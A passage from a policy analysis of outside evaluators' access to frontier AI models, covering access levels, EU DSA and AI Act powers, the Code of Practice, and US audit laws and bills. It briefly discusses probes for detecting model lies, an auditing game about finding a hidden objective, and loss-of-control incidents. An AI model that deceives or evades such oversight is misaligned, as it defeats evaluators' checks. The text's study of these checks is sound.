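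A legislator also should not treat these numbers as measurements of real evaluations. The models in the first two tasks have five input features and 56 artificial neurons in their hidden layers, and the data are synthetic. The language models are much larger, but the researchers studied only one question about them, using a benchmark. In every task the researchers trained the probes on labeled examples, while an evaluator of an unreleased model may have no confirmed lies to train probes on.

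Access in the experiment also stopped at hidden layers. It did not include fine-tuning, gradients, training data or internal documents, and the probe's next question could not depend on the last answer. Casper and colleagues based much of their case on fine-tuning and gradients, and the successful team in the auditing game had the training data. The finding that returns diminish after the first hidden layer therefore applies to one kind of white-box access. Goyal and colleagues say that their curves do not represent all possible evaluations.

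### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities, partly to give the EU code's word "appropriate" a concrete meaning. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Queries before release, versions saved during training, a version without refusal training, the chain of thought, and the ability to switch filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward a goal that the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters |
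| **Information** | The developer's standing instructions to the model, its tools and permissions, topics in or excluded from the training data, brief statements about internal tests, and the design and performance of safety filters | Settings for tools and word selection, and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | The composition of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act, and rules on employees' access |
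| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suitable for** | Minor updates and models that pose little risk | Models with significantly greater abilities | Models with a sudden large advance, when the decision to release depends on the test |

AL1 already gives evaluators far more access than customers get. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 today, because they consider it unlikely to create significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle most of the remaining risk. They knew of no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, so AL3 was still experimental in January 2026.

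The levels describe combinations of access and are not meant as a rigid scale. Charnock and colleagues say that a company may offer more on one dimension than on another. Access to log-probabilities, for example, can partly make up for a short evaluation.

The scheme distinguishes poorly between amounts of time. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum time, yet Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at AL1 will not have time to design their own tests or rerun them. The scheme also does not specify how many queries or how much computing power an evaluator gets. In the lie detection task, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the average text-only score from 0.70 to 0.86. A developer could comply with AL2 and still make the evaluation almost worthless by limiting the number of requests.

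### What a statute could fix

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that evaluators need at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under test. They also argue that it works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Cen is also one of the three researchers behind the 2026 experiment, which measured where black-box access fails.

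A statute could reasonably require the model access and information in AL1, including the version without refusal training. It would also have to guarantee at least 20 business days and enough queries for a reliable result. It should require evaluators to publish what access they had because, as Casper and colleagues rightly argue, nobody can interpret a result without knowing this. Otherwise, a clean report based on outputs alone may give the public more confidence than it deserves.

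The case for making AL2 the minimum is weaker than it seems. AL2 provides log-probabilities, which resemble the word probabilities that added about 0.04 to the average lie detection score at 3,000 transcripts. The hidden layer added much more, but evaluators would get it only with AL3. The experiment did not test fine-tuning, which is the strongest reason to choose AL2.

A single level of access would be too high for some tests and too low for others. White-box access for a fairness test would expose the developer to the security risks of deeper access while reducing the error only slightly. With only output access, an evaluator testing whether the developer is answering honestly could still be guessing after a thousand queries. An evaluator who needs more than the minimum could instead request the access her question requires and explain why, under a procedure like the one Kalkar and colleagues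 propose. A microbiologist testing whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens could begin with the version without refusal training, and ask for fine-tuning access if she suspected that the model was capable of more than its answers showed. A team looking for a hidden objective would have good grounds to ask for the weights and training data from the start.

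## European access rights and powers, 2022 to 2026

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, a researcher can request access to a large online platform by explaining what she needs, and a public authority, instead of the company, decides whether she gets it. The AI Act of 2024 gives researchers no such right over AI models. It gives access powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers also make some promises to outside evaluators in a voluntary code of practice.

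### Platform data for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. The DSA requires these companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or minors' health. Researchers can use Article 40 to study those risks and check whether the companies' countermeasures work.

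A platform does not choose who sees its unpublished data. That decision belongs to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its European base. For many of the largest platforms this is Ireland. The coordinator approves a researcher only if she meets these conditions:

- She belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests and discloses who funds the work.
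- She can keep the data secure and confidential.
- The data she wants, and the period for which she wants them, are necessary for her research and proportionate to its purpose.
- She commits to publishing the results free of charge.

A researcher studying whether a video platform recommends extreme dieting to teenagers probably needs records of what the platform showed to accounts of a certain age, because nobody outside the company can reconstruct them. She would find it much harder to justify requesting the teenagers' private messages, because she would learn little about the recommendations from them and would intrude far more on the users.

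If the coordinator approves, the procedure continues as follows:

1. The coordinator grants her the status of "vetted researcher" for that project only, and sends the platform a reasoned request with a deadline.
2. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.
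3. A platform that asks for changes must propose another way of giving access, or other data that would serve the same purpose.
4. The coordinator decides on the proposal within 15 days.
5. The platform gives access through the interface named in the request, such as a database or an API.

A platform that fears for its trade secrets can therefore negotiate over the form of access but cannot refuse it outright. It also cannot turn a researcher away because she has criticized it. Article 40 requires a minimum level of access but not equal access, so a platform may still give a friendly university more than the law requires.

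Researchers waited three years to use this procedure because it depended on detailed rules that the Commission adopted only in July 2025 and that took effect on October 29, 2025. The rules require each platform to publish an overview of its data, so that researchers know what they can request, and set up a mediation procedure for platforms that still object after the coordinator has decided. Their examples of data that researchers may request include the results of experiments with new features before launch, the closest thing a platform has to a developer's internal tests of an unreleased model.

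The coordinator has 80 working days to decide on an application. That wait is tolerable for a study of recommendations over several years, but it is four times as long as AEF-1's usual minimum for a whole model evaluation. An AI evaluator who waited that long would often get access after the release decision she wanted to inform.

### The fine against X

Article 40 has a simpler rule for publicly visible data, such as posts anyone can see. Academics and nonprofit researchers apply directly to the platform, which makes the first decision. Most of the disputes so far have arisen under this rule.

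The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. The fine covered three violations: paid "verified" badges that could mislead users, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers. X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for instance with automated tools, and the Commission found that X's application process created unnecessary barriers for them. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. In October 2025, the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome.

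Longpre and colleagues had asked AI developers to voluntarily waive restrictive terms of service for researchers. The DSA overrode X's terms by law, although the Commission took almost two years to establish that. Researchers have also gone to court to enforce Article 40 themselves, whereas Regulation FD gives investors no comparable claim. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data for a study of Germany's election. X contested the order, and the dispute was largely about whether German courts had jurisdiction over a company based in Ireland.

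All these cases concerned public data. They show that the Commission is willing to punish a company for obstructing researchers, but they are weak evidence about the procedure for unpublished data, which is the procedure that resembles access to an unreleased model.

Article 40 also applies to AI only where a model is part of a large platform. X offers its users the chatbot Grok, and in January 2026 the Commission opened a separate DSA investigation after manipulated sexual images appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That investigation concerns Grok's risks, not researchers' access. A vetted researcher could ask X for data on how Grok affects its users, but would have little basis for requesting a version without refusal training. Researchers would have no basis for requesting access from a developer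 that runs no large platform.

### The Commission's powers over models

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to Help Net Security, the harms that concern the Commission include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

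These duties began on August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, under the following provisions.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 90 | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | None directly, but the AI Office may then use its own powers |
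| Article 91 | The Commission | A need to assess compliance, or a justified request from the panel | It must supply documents and information |
| Article 92 | The AI Office, and experts the Commission appoints | Information under Article 91 was insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk | It must give access to the model |
| Article 93 | The Commission | A measure is necessary and appropriate | It must comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |
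| Article 101 | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to give information or access | It may have to pay a fine |

The European Commission's *Article 91* has the lowest threshold, since the Commission does not have to suspect a violation before requesting information. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for the answers.

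Outside experts have a limited role in starting an inquiry. The Commission appoints a scientific panel of 60 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the alert must describe the facts and give reasons. At least a simple majority of members must agree to it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office does not have to act on an alert.

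The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer, if this is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. This is the AI Act's closest equivalent to Article 40 of the DSA, which also requires access to be necessary and proportionate. But the panel uses the information to advise the Commission, whereas vetted researchers under Article 40 choose their own questions and publish their findings.

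### What Article 92 allows, and who may use it

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office the power to evaluate models after consulting the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states. It does not give METR, a university laboratory or any other evaluator a right to test a model. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. An outside researcher, such as a microbiologist, could take part only if the Commission appointed her, and she would be working on the Commission's question.

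The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may assess whether a developer complies with the Act when information requested under Article 91 is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risks from a model, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. Because "in particular" does not make an alert a condition, the AI Office can open an investigation on its own initiative.

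Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left much of the detail open. The European Commission filled in that detail with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on July 20, 2026. The regulation took effect on August 10, eight days after the enforcement powers. Under it, the Commission can ask for model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is at least as deep as AL3, the deepest level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The regulation does not name fine-tuning, but some employees of any large developer can fine-tune its models, so the power appears to cover that too.

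The access must still be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a fairness test would hardly justify a demand for the weights.

Several of the rules deal with problems that evaluators have had under voluntary arrangements:

- The Commission's decision may set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the interface, so a developer cannot comply in form and then slow the test to a crawl.
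- The developer may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation.
- The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that cannot see the questions cannot train the model to answer them.

The Commission finds its experts through an open call, from which it can build a standing list, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, as well as contracts with the developer in question or any other over at least the previous 12 months.

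This last criterion is sensible but awkward, because the people with the most experience of testing unreleased models have usually gained it under agreements with developers. The panel illustrates the problem, since its members include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify anyone. If they did, it would have a much smaller pool to choose from.

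### Measures and fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It does not need an evaluation to request compliance with the Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. If a developer offers during talks with the AI Office to fix a problem, the Commission may make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

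The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the facts suggests a violation.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission does not have to prove that a model was dangerous to fine its developer for refusing access for an evaluation.

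Losing the European market may threaten a large developer more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data protection company, expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its operator can prove compliance may do more damage than a single penalty.

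### What a developer can contest

The Act gives developers several chances to object, mostly about procedure. Recital 164 (Springlex, 2024) extends to them the rights that manufacturers have under EU product law. *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) sets out these rights. An authority must give the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. Unless the matter is too urgent, it must also give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before taking the measure.

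A developer can ask for more time if it explains why. It can also object to an expert the Commission has appointed, for instance because the expert lacks independence or expertise. The Commission may end the appointment in response only if the developer proves its objection "manifestly and unequivocally". This standard keeps developers from vetoing critical experts, though a good but arguable objection is unlikely to succeed.

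Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer also gets the documents the findings rely on. Outside lawyers and technical experts the developer hires may see the rest of the file without redactions if they do not disclose what they read. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul a decision ordering access, as with any binding Commission decision, but a lawsuit does not normally suspend the order.

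Article 40 lets platforms respond to an access request by proposing an alternative, but AI developers have no such right. The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" before it requests access, in which the developer can describe its own tests and safeguards and suggest a narrower approach. Developers also cannot refuse access on the ground of trade secrets.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Recital 167 adds public and national security to the interests to be protected. The implementing regulation extends these duties to experts the Commission appoints, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

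Developers were worried about confidentiality well before the powers took effect. In May 2025, a network of model evaluators from EU countries reviewed third-party assessments at a workshop to inform the Commission's rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that such reviews might intensify these worries. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the draft rules for the legal certainty they provided.

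Confidentiality can keep the public from learning what an evaluation finds. Vetted researchers under the DSA must publish their results, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. An evaluation could therefore lead to a fix that the public never hears about. The Commission would know more about a commercial model than any outside evaluator had before, but a hospital choosing between two models might learn nothing from the evaluation.

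### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, but it does not require outside testers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and completed in July 2025, goes further. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission considers the Code's commitments when setting fines.

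Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory commits to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience with model evaluations and suitable security, and they must agree to protect confidential information that they receive. The commitment has two exceptions:

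- **A similarly safe model.** The developer may skip outside tests for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as an earlier one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable.
- **No evaluator available.** The developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

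The developer initially decides whether an exception applies and explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on the model. The first exception is reasonable for a minor update, but it can become circular because the judgment that the new model is no more dangerous rests largely on the developer's own tests, which outside tests could check. The second reflects a shortage of evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms will also find fewer evaluators willing to accept them.

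The Code promises evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Its definition of "appropriate" covers "best practice", "the state of the art" and "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their three access levels, but their reading does not bind the Commission. A developer could argue that access through an interface, with little information about the model, is still best practice.

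The Code's separate promise on testing after release comes closest to what Longpre and colleagues had asked for. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market and its chain of thought, as well as access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as one without refusal training. They also agree to publish the criteria by which they judge applications and not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission. Similarly safe models are exempt here too.

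The microbiologist could therefore apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for such a version, but the company writes the criteria, decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and chooses among the applicants. The Code does not require it to offer every successful applicant the same terms.

Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators must meet five conditions in return:

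1. They do not deliberately disrupt the service.
2. They do not deliberately misuse confidential user data.
3. They do not use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws.

That procedure must not let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase a systemic risk. An evaluator who found that a model helps with a dangerous pathogen might therefore have to wait much longer to publish.

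This safe harbor is better than what most researchers had before, because it covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits. But it protects only people the company has already admitted. It also belongs to the commitment on testing after release, so an evaluator who tests a model before release needs a similar clause in her contract. Finally, the phrase "legal or technical" leaves a gap, because a developer could let a critic's access lapse after a harsh report, choose someone else for the next model, and argue that it had kept its promise.

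The Code still lets signatories hire and pay their own evaluators. Shortly after its publication, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They calculated that if each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They also proposed a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. The fund would address evaluators' incentive to please the developers that hire them, but it would need those developers' cooperation.

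The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for evaluators. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does, but it makes no promise to outside evaluators.

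### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August, the Commission spent a year in technical talks with developers about compliance. It calls these talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and said it would continue them and use formal powers where they proved insufficient.

The Commission used one of those powers within weeks. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer, dates the first formal requests for information to August 24 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The document was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead its readers. Mondaq explains that companies do not have to answer a simple request about AI systems in general. Article 91, however, requires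 model developers to reply, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine them if they don't.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. The other concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

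In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 reports that these replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq connects that number with training data, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about outside evaluators. If the replies include the contracts with evaluators, the AI Office can compare how the same developer treated different evaluators, which nobody outside the companies has been able to do. Article 78 would limit how much of that comparison it could publish. A request for information does not imply that a company has broken the law.

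Neither account mentions an evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office has been preparing for more ambitious evaluations, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* sought advice from experts on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. According to the Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Virkkunen maintained that the EU has the tools it needs for such cases. Until the AI Office uses Article 92 against a reluctant developer, nobody can tell how quickly it would get access or how well the rules on logging and expert independence work.

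In spring 2026, the Commission tried for weeks to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, but its power to demand access had not yet taken effect. It could now order access if the Act covers the model. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and a developer that supplies a model only to selected organizations outside Europe can argue that it has not placed the model on that market. An American order like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 could also put a developer under conflicting legal duties, because the Commission's staff and experts are foreign users too.

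Evaluators a developer turns away have little recourse in the meantime. The AI Office has an online complaints tool, but Help Net Security reports that it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A separate provision lets companies that build products on a model complain about its developer, but evaluators as such cannot use it. The AI Office also takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors. An evaluator under contract could probably use that channel to report interference with her work, but one the developer never admitted probably could not.

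## US laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

The European Commission can order a developer to open its model to experts it appoints. American lawmakers have mostly preferred a method from company accounting, in which the developer hires a private auditor and the government checks that it did. In 2026 Illinois made such audits mandatory for the largest developers, and California passed laws to designate and register organizations that could conduct them. In July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require audits nationally.

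These laws and bills differ in which developers must admit an evaluator, who chooses and pays the evaluator, what access the evaluator is guaranteed, who controls publication, and whether a developer must treat evaluators equally.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large developers, and it went further than the other two by requiring an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

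According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, and covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to government agencies, summarizes the main terms. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

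Under Illinois SB 315, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, so the audit's value depends on how demanding that framework is. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including assessment of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. If a framework commits the developer to outside tests for biological risks before every major release, the auditor would check that the tests took place. If it commits the developer only to consider outside tests where appropriate, the auditor may find full compliance even though nobody outside the company tested the model.

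The developers had some influence on the rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who qualifies as an auditor, what the audit includes and how to protect proprietary information. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

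### California's verifiers and auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed SB 813 shortly before it became law. In that version, an independent verification organization (IVO) is an auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise. The IVO could check whether a system complies with state law, or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". According to the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), the 2025 version of AB 1405 set minimum standards for audits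 that other state statutes require.

Neither statute requires a developer to undergo an audit. The uninvited microbiologist could register as an auditor or join a designated organization, and the developer could still turn her away without giving a reason. But the laws provide a public authority that decides who is qualified, which an access right would need. If California later adopted a minimum-access duty, it could use the designation to determine who qualifies instead of leaving that decision to developers.

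### Government testing and the draft of June 2026

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different approach, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit systems that cross a threshold of computing power for testing before release. Because the government would run the tests, a developer could not choose a lenient examiner. The microbiologist would take part only if the program brought her in. Congress has not passed the bill.

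In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft would have required developers to undergo audits by IVOs licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Developers would have had to report any hazard their IVO found, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, which relays a FedScoop report, adds that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have hired the IVO themselves, undergone checks twice a year and given the IVO full access to their records.

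The draft also contained a three-year freeze on state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the freeze could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. On June 16, 203 lawmakers from 42 state legislatures signed a letter against the freeze. They predicted that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

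### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day. It has not passed either chamber.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would create a compliance audit for large developers and a deeper assessment for very large ones.

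The bill's compliance audit requirement would apply to a developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that spent $3 billion and had $200 million in revenue in that time would need an audit under this bill but not under the Illinois law. Once a year, the developer would hire an auditor to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

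The auditor would get timely access to all the materials, records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The developer could require the auditor to read documents on the premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is unclear about how much the government would see, because one clause gives it only the redacted report and another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything redacted.

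**The IVO's assessment.** This would apply to a developer that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including its safeguards for models used only inside the company, so a weak framework would not protect a developer from a bad report. The procedure is as follows:

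1. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, licenses organizations that show their independence from the AI industry and submit an adequate plan of their methods.
2. The developer hires one of them.
3. The IVO reports at least every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will act on the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.
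5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Because the Under Secretary gets the report directly, a developer could not hide an unwelcome finding from the government. The developer would still redact the public version, but only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security and a few other interests. The attorney general, or a participating state attorney general, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad. The bill has no such review for compliance audits.

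The IVO's right of access resembles the auditor's, with stricter limits on the security conditions that a developer may impose. The IVO must also describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day.

The bill does not mention log-probabilities, fine-tuning, a minimum number of days or a version of the model without refusal training. An IVO assessing whether a model's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate could argue that it reasonably needs all of these. An auditor who only has to check compliance with a framework would find that harder to argue.

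The bill would bar victims of a catastrophe caused by an AI model from suing a licensed IVO that had assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity would probably bring more evaluators into the market, since few small organizations could insure themselves against claims for a billion-dollar disaster. It would also give IVOs one less reason to be careful. The bill partly offsets this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke the license of an IVO whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer ignored its advice.

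The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so it would not stop a developer from suing an IVO for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator with an embarrassing finding has more immediate reason to fear that suit than one over a catastrophe.

### The texts compared

None of these laws and bills requires a developer to treat evaluators equally. The table gives the answers to the other four questions and the status of each law or bill in early December 2026.

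| Text | Status | Who must admit an evaluator | Who chooses and pays | Guaranteed access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | For an audit of the developer's own framework | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Nobody | Whoever wants an audit | None | No report required |
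| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, not passed | Developers above a computing threshold | The government does the testing | The model, before release | Government holds the results |
| Great American AI Act | Draft; frontier provisions now in the FRONTIER Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Full access to records | Developer must report hazards that the IVO finds |
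| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill, in committee | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill, in committee | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The same, with narrower security limits | Same, but government gets the full report and can review redactions |

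Wherever a private organization does the work, the developer chooses it, though the law can limit the choice by requiring competence, independence or a license. Only the organization that is hired gets a right of access. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO hired by a developer would have stronger legal claims than any of the evaluators whom developers invited up to 2025, but an equally qualified IVO that nobody had hired would have none.

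An audit is meant to give regulators and the public assurance about one company. One auditor at a time is enough for that, so the question of equal treatment hardly comes up. Developers would lose much of their power to withhold information from an evaluator, but they could still replace the evaluator. Nothing in the bill restricts a developer from hiring a competitor after an IVO writes a harsh report. Under Rule 17g-5, the arranger of a structured finance deal also kept its choice of rating agency, but rival agencies could see the data.

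American accounting law protects the independence of auditors better than the FRONTIER Act protects that of AI evaluators. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose a listed company's auditor, and requires the partner in charge to rotate off after five years. The FRONTIER Act includes neither rule. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

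### Evaluators the developer did not choose

No enacted US law gives evaluators a right to examine a developer that has not hired them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to accept government testers. The FRONTIER Act contains two narrower provisions that could allow access.

The Under Secretary could at any time require a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment, or "a licensed IVO" to submit a report, for instance to reproduce earlier findings or after a serious incident. This wording is not limited to the IVO that the developer hired. The clause on access likewise covers "an IVO" that needs information for an assessment the bill requires. Together, the clauses might let the Under Secretary send a competing IVO to repeat an assessment with suspiciously favorable results. They could also mean only that the developer's own IVO must report early. If Congress wanted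 the Under Secretary to be able to send a different IVO, the bill would need to say so clearly.

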